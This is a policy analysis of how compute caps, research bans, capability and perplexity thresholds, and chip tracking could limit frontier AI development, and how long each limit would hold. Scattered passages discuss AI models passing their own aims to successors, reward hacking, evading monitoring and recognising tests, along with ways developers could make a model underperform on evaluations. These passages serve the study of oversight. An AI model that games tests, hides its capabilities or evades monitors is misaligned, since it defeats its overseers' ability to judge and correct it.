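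Catch-up estimates are also very sensitive to which models are in the data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply a fivefold improvement every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. Scher's range is less extreme, but it is still somewhat sensitive to the choice of models because only a handful lie along each line.

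The level of the cap determines which rate of progress matters. Under a cap far below the compute used to train existing models, such as the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, developers would be trying to rebuild capabilities that already exist, so the relevant rate is that of catch-up progress. For a cap at or above the current frontier, the relevant rate is that of frontier progress, which is probably slower.

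### Gains that appear only at large scale

Nearly all these estimates come from years when training compute was growing very fast, so methods might not have improved as quickly under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining small models with and without the main innovations since 2012.

The first set of experiments removed one improvement at a time from a small transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs (an older design) to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the gains partly overlap.

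This was far short of the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found for 2012 to 2023. The researchers therefore trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the trend to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023, gave an advantage of 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7. The total gain over the period comes to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware in the same time.

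The extrapolation is long, because the LSTMs in the experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the largest gains appear. The researchers also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the general finding is plausible, because developers often report that an idea's value changes with scale.

Methods can keep improving when compute stops growing. On these estimates, a developer with 1.3×10^22 FLOP in both 2012 and 2023 would still have gained 3,360-fold from better methods. But most of that gain would have come at once, when transformers arrived in 2017. The other improvements together give about 9.5-fold, which is only around 1.5-fold a year even if they all came after 2017. Progress in methods under a cap might therefore be slow for years and then jump. If future innovations behave like the transformer, the jump would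 be smaller under a lower cap.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 study by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, finds a similar rate using a different method. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the whole period, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together made training 1.57 times as efficient each year.

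That figure is low partly because the experiment leaves out post-training and uses models too small to benefit from innovations that mainly keep very large runs from breaking down. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones, which can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm. Most of the datasets they compared were selected from the same stock of web pages, and developers can't keep filtering a fixed stock forever.

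| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training at up to 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 1.49–1.65x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small models | 2.1x | Not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5–64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3.5x | 2–40x |
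| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, from test scores | 6x | 1–50x |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2–50x |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60x | 2–200x |

The ranges don't all cover the same kinds of uncertainty. The first reflects only the noise in one experiment, while the last is a researcher's judgement about everything that could be wrong.

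### Whether a limit also slows research

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a limit could slow algorithmic progress by restricting experiments. Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model of this. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments, then

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The constant λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how much harder further improvements become as methods get better. If compute for experiments, E, grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency, A, eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore eventually halve the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

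The researchers applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. They measured AI progress by the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. The model projected that AI would reach month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. If the model is right, a slowdown in compute growth could delay this milestone by four years. Both dates may be too late, because the paper assumed that task length doubles every seven months, and progress seems to have sped up since 2024.

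In this model, a spending freeze can be a much tighter limit than a cap on the FLOP used in each run, because the freeze also covers experiments. In the simple example, the cap was tighter. Under a cap, a developer can keep buying chips and running more experiments below the cap, so E can keep growing. If all the developer's spending on research and training is frozen, E grows only as chips get cheaper. Suppose that before the freeze, research compute was growing fivefold a year, like the largest training runs, and algorithmic efficiency was growing 3.5-fold. The freeze would eventually reduce growth in algorithmic efficiency to about 1.24-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow by about 1.6-fold a year under the freeze and by 3.5-fold under the cap.

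A cap on all research compute would slow progress even more. In the model, methods improve ever more slowly when E is constant. For illustration, if β is 1 and methods start out improving threefold a year, they become 3.2 times as efficient after two years instead of 9 times, and 6.5 times after five years instead of 243 times.

How well this describes real research depends on how much of that research needs large amounts of compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, using around 10^21 FLOP. Even MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 would permit experiments a thousand times as large. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, which Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described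 as a common problem. A cap would prevent developers from finding out which ideas work above it. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially for this reason. Scher notes that there is no public answer to how much compute limits frontier research.

AI systems that do research could weaken the link. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that compute is the only bottleneck. In an appendix they add research labour, L:

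growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1−α) × growth of E + α × growth of L],

where α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. Human researchers are scarce and take years to train. A company with a capable AI researcher could run more copies of it, using inference compute that a training cap doesn't restrict. Better methods would then produce better AI researchers, which would improve the methods further.

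This feedback would run away if doubling all the research effort so far more than doubled algorithmic efficiency. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho now thinks a runaway is less likely than he once did, because much past progress seems to have come from scaling up a few innovations. He still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year once AI systems have automated AI research. Better training data could be one source of such gains, since automated researchers could try many datasets and keep the ones that work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow this acceleration but not stop it.

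### Gains that need little new training

Epoch AI cites a 2023 finding by Davidson and colleagues that individual post-training techniques usually gave a model the same improvement as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. These figures are not yearly rates. Anthropic once put the yearly gain from post-training at threefold, but called this an informal estimate and didn't explain it.

Reasoning models bring a similar benefit. On mathematics and science tests, the first of them did about as well as conventional models would have with ten times the training compute. In exchange, the developer or its customers pay for extra computation every time they use the model. Limits that cover only training compute or training spending don't count that cost. Cheaper chips can therefore improve performance even under a strict cap on training compute, because the same inference budget pays for longer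 reasoning each year.

Distillation can save even more training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold, excluding the compute used to train BERT. Developers can use distillation to reproduce a known capability with less compute, which probably explains part of the high catch-up rates. It is much less useful for going beyond the best existing model, because the smaller model has to learn from one that has already been trained.

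A cap well below the frontier therefore leaves a gap if existing models remain in use, as they would under MIRI's draft, because developers could use models like Grok 4 as teachers for small models trained under the cap. Aguirre's rule for counting compute, which adds the teacher's FLOP to the student's total, would close this gap if inspectors could tell where the training data came from.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

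The researchers Pilz, Heim and Brown have pointed out that greater efficiency lets more organisations afford to reach a given capability, and also lets the best-funded developers build more capable models. A limit on the largest runs slows the best-funded developers but does little to stop existing capabilities from spreading to more organisations.

At 2025 prices, the chip time for a training run the size of Grok 4's costs about $210 million. If methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.32-fold, reaching the same capability will cost about $210,000 after five years. If methods instead improve sixfold a year, it will cost about $420,000 after three years. In 2024, CNAS estimated a similar decline, with the cost of training to a given capability falling about a thousandfold every five years. It expected developers without access to the newest chips to reach former frontier capabilities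 only two to three years late.

If a limit stops the leading developers from advancing, everyone else can catch up. That may be acceptable if models at the limit are safe for anyone to have. Otherwise, the limit has to cover a growing number of organisations, and inspectors have to find ever smaller clusters. Others would catch up more slowly if leading companies kept their methods secret, as some had begun to do by 2024, because fewer developers would benefit from each improvement. The leaders would still gain from their own improvements.

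### How long each limit holds

How long a limit lasts depends on how much improvement it has to withstand. The main test in the table below is when the largest permitted run reaches 100 times the effective compute of today's largest run. That increase is slightly smaller than the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, using their average value of k. The column without a limit assumes that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The spending freeze and the compute cap both start at today's frontier, and hardware improves 1.32-fold a year. The last column gives the time until a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model as capable as Grok 4.

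| Yearly gain from methods | Years to 100x with no limit | Years to 100x with a spending freeze | Years to 100x with a compute cap | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x (low) | 2.2 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 13 |
| 3x (lower middle) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6x (upper middle) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 16x (high) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

For a limit that starts at the frontier, the two middle rows are the most credible, because the low rate leaves out post-training and the high rate describes catching up. At those middle rates, a fixed compute cap would hold for between two and a half and a little over four years, and a spending freeze for between two and a little over three. Compared with no limit, the cap would add a delay of about two and a half years if methods improve threefold a year, but only 15 months if they improve sixfold. The cap would hold ten months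 longer than the freeze at 3x and less than two months longer at 16x, so the choice between them matters most when methods improve slowly.

MIRI's lower ceiling leaves a much larger gap to close, but the faster catch-up rates apply to it. At 6x to 16x a year, permitted models would match Grok 4 after about two to three and a half years, rather than the five or more that MIRI's threefold rate implies. MIRI's draft therefore depends heavily on its ban on research into better methods.

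All these figures assume that research continues at its present speed. If a spending freeze covered experiments, the model of Whitfill and colleagues implies that effective compute would eventually grow only 1.6-fold a year, and a 100-fold increase at that rate would take about nine years. If AI systems took over the research and improved methods by five orders of magnitude in a year, then in less than seven months a run of 10^24 FLOP would match Grok 4.

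## Keeping a limit meaningful as methods improve

A fixed compute cap permits more capable models every year, because developers get more out of each FLOP. Governments could lower the cap as methods improve, restrict the research that improves them, or limit models' capabilities instead of their training compute. All three would be harder for inspectors to verify than a cap on very large training runs.

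### Lowering the cap on a schedule

To hold the effective compute of the largest legal run constant, the cap has to fall as fast as methods improve. If methods become g times as efficient each year, then after t years

cap = starting cap ÷ g^t.

The cap has halved when g^t equals 2, so

halving time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln g.

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a compute cap must halve every 7.6 months to remain equally strict, or every 4.6 months if they become six times as efficient. A spending limit would have to fall faster, because chips also get cheaper. If the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.32-fold a year, the spending limit must halve about every six months with threefold efficiency gains and about every four months with sixfold gains.

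A schedule based on the wrong rate is still better than none. Suppose the cap halves every 7.6 months, which would offset a threefold yearly improvement in methods, but methods improve sixfold a year. The effective compute of the largest legal run then doubles each year and takes 6.6 years to grow 100-fold, compared with 2.6 years under a fixed cap. If instead the cap falls sixfold a year and methods improve only threefold, the largest legal run loses half its effective compute each year, and developers can no longer match their own older models.

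Choosing the rate would be difficult, because published estimates range from under 2x to 60x a year and the rate of progress can change abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined 13 OpenAI models. It found that their error in predicting unseen text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Part of this probably came from more compute rather than better methods. Still, a treaty signed in 2025 with a schedule based on the previous three years could have been badly out of date within months.

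Negotiators could write the schedule into the treaty or leave it to an international agency, as Aguirre proposes. An agency could correct a bad estimate, but it would depend on data from developers, who would have a reason to understate their progress. It could also become deadlocked, and if the cap stayed fixed in the meantime, permitted capability would rise as methods improved. A schedule written into the treaty would keep lowering the cap until members agreed to stop it. A treaty could combine the two by making the reductions automatic and letting the agency change their speed.

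The table shows how long a cap would take to fall to much lower levels from 5×10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's training run. The hardware column is based on H100s running at 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Cap | Hardware that could reach it | Years at 3x | Years at 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,300 H100s for 100 days | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 230 H100s for 100 days | 5.7 | 3.5 |
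| 10^22 FLOP | One H100 for nearly eight months | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| 10^21 FLOP | One H100 for about three weeks | 11.9 | 7.3 |

A declining cap can work for some years, but each reduction makes it harder to police. As the cap falls, it eventually affects universities and small firms that a high cap would leave out. At a cap of 10^22 FLOP, the chip time for an illegal run would cost about $4,200 at 2025 prices, and any laboratory or business with a single leading chip could do one. Inspectors would have to monitor almost every AI chip in the world or accept missing many violations. Governments could exempt useful specialised models, such as those for medicine, but inspectors would then have to check what each small model was for.

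### Restricting research into better methods

A cap could fall more slowly if methods improved more slowly. Scher, a researcher at MIRI, examines how governments could verify a ban on the research that improves methods. He leaves open exactly what to prohibit and uses MIRI's draft treaty as his example. The treaty would restrict frontier AI research, other work on general-purpose capabilities and possibly the design of better AI chips. Governments might also prohibit work that undermines inspection, such as methods for training one model across many scattered sites. Some research would remain legal under supervision.

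Scher expects that criminalising the prohibited research would cut worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls this figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a threefold yearly gain would become 1.12-fold at most, and a declining cap would have to halve only about every six years. This estimate is probably too hopeful, since the remaining effort might include a well-funded secret state programme.

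As long as humans do most of the research, there are fairly few people to monitor. Scher thinks tens of thousands of researchers is a reasonable estimate, although counts range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. He gives most weight to intelligence gathering and whistleblowers for finding secret projects. A treaty could offer informants money, and asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial misconduct 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers or search buildings with a warrant from an international judge.

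Known AI companies would face closer supervision, submitting research plans in advance and sending results for review before publication. Inspectors could work inside the company, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Monitoring software could run on employees' computers, and the most sensitive staff might have to work in secure rooms without personal devices. Scher thinks automated checks would work best, with an AI system reading a company's code and experiment logs and passing only suspected violations to a human inspector. This would keep trade secrets from the inspectors, but they would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the AI system.

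Someone who develops an illegal method on a few hidden chips will eventually want to use it in a large training run, and the largest clusters are the easiest to monitor. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of runs on declared clusters for methods that nobody has published or registered. This would stop the violator from getting the full benefit of the hidden experiments, though it would not find the experiments themselves.

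Its weak point is a secret data centre large enough for both the experiments and the final run, which Scher considers the hardest problem for the whole scheme. Many innovations need fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, and he knows of no way to reliably find clusters that small. At present a violator also needs skilled researchers, who could reveal the violation. Once AI systems can do the research, hidden chips and a copy of a capable model may be enough.

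Scher admits that improvements in training data are hard to define and detect, and suggests limiting AI-generated text or the subjects that training data may cover. If Patel and Han are right that newer data contributed more to efficient pre-training than newer recipes did, a ban that stopped new algorithms but missed better data could still allow most of the gains in efficiency.

Computer scientists often publish code and early results freely, but under pre-publication review an official would decide what they could share. The US already classifies nuclear weapons designs by default, and a 1951 law lets the government keep some patent applications secret. But AI research has a much wider range of uses, and Scher acknowledges that it is inherently difficult to predict what a piece of research will lead to. A cautious reviewer would probably block a lot of harmless work.

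Surveillance could extend beyond researchers to everyone who uses AI systems. Scher proposes running classifiers over everything users type and everything the systems produce, to detect banned research. He warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry much less of this risk, but on their own they would work badly against a project with few human members. The research ban is most useful for keeping law-abiding companies from improving their methods, and offers far less assurance against a capable state that has decided to cheat.

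### Tying progress to capability

A limit on capability does not need adjusting as methods improve, because it applies to the finished model however the developer made it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei outlined US legislation that takes this approach. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, government agencies or licensed organisations would test it, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Regulators could block a model that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

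Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes developers can build it safely. A threshold tied to safeguards suits this position better than a compute cap, because a company that improves its safeguards can continue development. If Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models are right, compute is also a poor guide to which models need attention.

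The AI Futures Project says that rules tied to safety also reward companies for using safer but more expensive designs and for taking unsafe models out of use. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, slowing down may help, but it is more important to stop using that model until the problem is fixed. Rules of this kind also give companies a strong motive to persuade assessors that their models are safe.

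Eli Lifland of the same group prefers limits on research compute for now. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he supports giving the government power to block dangerous models but expects disputed judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would make abuse harder, but officials would still have to judge how dangerous a model is. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objects that the regulator would be a single point of failure and that established companies would end up writing the rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

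### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Amodei also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait is meant to keep people involved between generations of models. Anthropic has adopted, on a trial basis, a 14-day wait that exempts safety work.

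Lifland finds the idea promising but the proposed wait too short. In his group's forecasting model, a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide distributions. The projection for the longer wait also makes the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement from January 2027. Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that even six more generations of models would add only 84 days at 14 days each.

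The AI Futures Project, which suggested a longer wait of nine months, points out that the public would probably get to use a model before the developer could use it for research, which would give society more time to react. Developers would also lose little under the rule if AI turns out to speed up research only slightly, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to oppose it.

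To enforce this rule, an outsider has to know when training ended, whether the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, and what the developer uses it for. A company could evade the rule by making many small updates that each fall short of "significantly greater" capability, by continually adjusting a model so that the end of training is hard to date, or by describing capabilities research as safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research in a model's activity logs, but would drop the exemption for safety work if it made the rule too easy to game. Enforcement would require far more access than counting chips does, because auditors would have to see what a company's most valuable systems are doing.

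### Perplexity as a limit

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first criteria would concern how well people can monitor a model.

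Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds on perplexity together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure eight days earlier (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It comes from the probability that a model gives to each token of a text before seeing it:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n,

where p₁ is the probability of the first correct token and n is the number of tokens. Better predictions give a lower score. GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to a typical probability of 37% and 40% for the correct token.

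OpenAI's models began solving long-standing open mathematics problems at a score of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. He doesn't know which abilities those will be, and nobody had predicted the earlier ones from the scores. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

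A developer can measure perplexity throughout pre-training and stop the run at the agreed score, whereas most other tests of capability may reveal a dangerous ability only in a finished model. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a FLOP count does not capture.

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. Developers use different training data and test sets, a score doesn't translate directly into ability at particular tasks, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value. Perplexity also doesn't capture what models gain from reasoning at length. Anthropic's chief science officer emphasized this last point in his reply (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results after pre-training, can greatly improve the model without changing its pre-training score. The table gives Kaplan's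 figures for four OpenAI models, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

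A limit at 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pre-training alone could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers want. He would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, resident auditors and a waiting period. This covers more of what matters than a single number, but the parties would have much more to dispute.

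OpenAI's proposal is also less complete than a compute cap. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it specifies no initial limit, inspector or penalty. Outsiders also cannot check scores based on OpenAI's private code. A common test would need text that no developer had trained on and a correction for the different ways models divide text into tokens. The inspector would have to run the test on the actual model and keep the text secret afterwards.

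### How a developer could hide capability

Under a perplexity limit, a developer would want its model to score worse than it should. It could submit an early version of the model, or leave text like that in the test out of pre-training and add it later. Testing the finished model would catch the second trick, but it would catch the first only if the inspector could confirm that the tested model was the one the company used.

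A company can lower a finished model's test scores by training it to fail questions about dangerous subjects, or by withholding the tools that bring out its full ability. The AI Futures Project suggests that inspectors briefly train the model on the tested tasks, which may bring hidden skills back. It also suggests having automated auditors search the company's records for signs that the company taught the model to underperform. These checks could catch many cases, but Scher notes that no one can currently establish an upper bound on what a model can do, and that models are getting better at recognising tests. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, though a high score can still prove that it has crossed a threshold.

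Resident evaluators could compare test results with the company's own records. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, reports that they are giving less to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that written risk assessments would constrain a company that wanted to game them. A state that wanted to hide a model could keep it at an undeclared site, where evaluators would not see it. Enforcing capability limits therefore depends on finding hidden chips as much as enforcing compute caps does, and it requires far deeper access to declared chips.

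### When the limits should relax or end

Each of these rules needs a way to loosen once developers can proceed safely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

Finke judges possible exit conditions for a compute cap by whether they track the real danger, whether states can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent. He gives most weight to tracking the danger, then to preserving states' freedom. The criteria often conflict. For example, states can easily tell when a fixed expiry date has passed, but the date doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and developers who expect the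 limit to lapse can use the time to prepare for a rapid expansion.

A council of experts could follow the danger more closely. But governments might reject its estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe, or refuse to let it decide for them. Finke suggests that governments could instead ask the council whether researchers have solved specific problems named in advance, such as proving that an AI system meets stated safety requirements. OpenAI's milestone for monitoring would be a condition of this kind. It is easier to judge than whether a system is "safe enough", but developers might meet it while other dangers remained.

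States would probably also insist on a right to withdraw. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on a scenario where a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began could leave before its rival was ready. This assumes that a training run at the limit needs a very large facility. Under a low or declining cap, an outsider could assemble the necessary chips much sooner, and members might demand a shorter notice period, which would give everyone else less warning.

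Overall, he recommends beginning with a fixed period and creating an organisation at the start to work out the conditions for later relaxation. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This plan postpones the hardest decision until governments know more about the risks, but the cap has to remain effective in the meantime. Since a fixed cap at today's frontier might remain effective for only two and a half to four years, a longer initial period would need a falling cap or restrictions on research from the beginning.

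## Finding the chips

Compute caps, research bans and capability limits all fail if a developer can train on chips that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide prevention into three tasks: finding the chips that already exist, tracking new ones from the factory to a monitored building, and checking what the monitored chips compute. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as the compute needed for training falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

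MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification methods recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. Many data centres are never used to train AI, and inspectors can watch the chip supply more easily than the buildings because so few companies make the chips.

### Declaring existing chips

An authority would start by asking owners what chips they have. MIRI's draft treaty would require them to declare any "covered chip cluster", originally a set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work on the same job.

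Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to find the covered clusters on its territory and submit a register of them. The register would list the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and how they connect to one another. Governments would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction, because someone might repair it.

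Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could keep operating where it is, under monitoring. Clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger monitored buildings, and their owners would use them remotely. Governments could offer cheap electricity in return, or buy the chips.

Officials would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of these records. Even a secret state project probably bought some of its chips through a company that keeps accounts.

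Under an appendix to the draft, governments would have to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. These deadlines are close to the 1.2, 12 and 117 days that clusters of those sizes would need to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. Governments could meet them only by starting the search before the treaty took effect, which the appendix assumes they would do. For the smallest covered clusters, the appendix allows two years, which contradicts the 120 days in the treaty text but is probably more realistic.

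Scher and colleagues argue that old chips matter even though new production will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the world's total. An old stock large enough for an illegal run will still be large enough after the world's total has doubled.

### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to account for, because nearly all the leading ones depend on ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography (pattern-printing) machines, TSMC's factories, and high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. No other company can match TSMC's scale in advanced packaging, which joins this memory to the logic chips that do the arithmetic.

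Inspectors would record each chip when TSMC or another manufacturer makes it, then follow it through testing, packaging and assembly until someone installs it in a declared data centre. They would also monitor memory production. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors could also check whether a manufacturer was registering every chip it made. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that a factory's floor area and number of lithography machines put an upper limit on its output. If the register showed far fewer chips than that limit, the manufacturer would have to explain the difference.

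Koopmanschap and Barten think this kind of tracking is technically sufficient today, partly because governments could halt production at a handful of factories as a last resort. They leave aside the legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles. One of these is that TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, which China doesn't recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for inspecting Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect them under an agreement that also includes the United States.

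China's own production is a bigger problem. Huawei designs AI chips, and Chinese factories can make chips without TSMC. Customs records don't show chips that are made and used in China. If China joined the treaty, inspectors could work in its factories as they would in Taiwan. If it stayed out, other countries could estimate its output from intelligence and from the machines it had bought, but they couldn't track where individual chips went. Control over ASML and TSMC would also achieve less as China built more of the supply chain for itself.

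The draft treaty's requirement that both the United States and China approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment is meant to limit this. It would give each country a veto over the other's imports, which neither would accept easily.

A secret factory is a more remote worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build one for frontier AI chips, because the process is too complex and the plant too large. Building one secretly might become possible if future training methods worked well on simpler chips, but hidden data centres would then be much harder to find than the factory.

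Registered chips could also go missing later. Regulators could require chips to report their location, for example by replying to signals from several servers. The delay in each reply shows roughly how far the chip is from that server. But according to MIRI, a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key from a present-day chip and use it to fake the location. For now, inspectors would have to count the chips in person.

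### The chips nobody has traced

Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its data, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten use these data to estimate how much could be hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. It isn't an estimate of how many chips someone is hiding, because most may be doing ordinary work for firms that never appear in public records. Smugglers may have taken others to China.

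An inspector can know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only about 15% of the 20.2 million. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says it may miss sites that no news report or database mentions, and that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power. Even when it has analysed a site perfectly, it may not know which AI company uses the chips.

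These gaps reflect the limits of what a nonprofit can learn from public documents. A government could demand sales records, enter buildings and question staff, so it should be able to account for far more than 78%. The share it found would depend on whether it wanted to find everything, and a government running a secret project would not want to.

### What satellites can find

Satellites allow one country to check another without its permission. Once a site is known, satellite images can help estimate how much computing power it holds. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of a data centre in Nebraska, combines satellite images with regulatory filings, data on which chips were available, and a model of how much power the visible cooling equipment could support. It estimates that the site supplies 237 MW to its computers and holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s.

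Cooling equipment is the main clue because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat and typically has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Its computers can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and such equipment is unusual on a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

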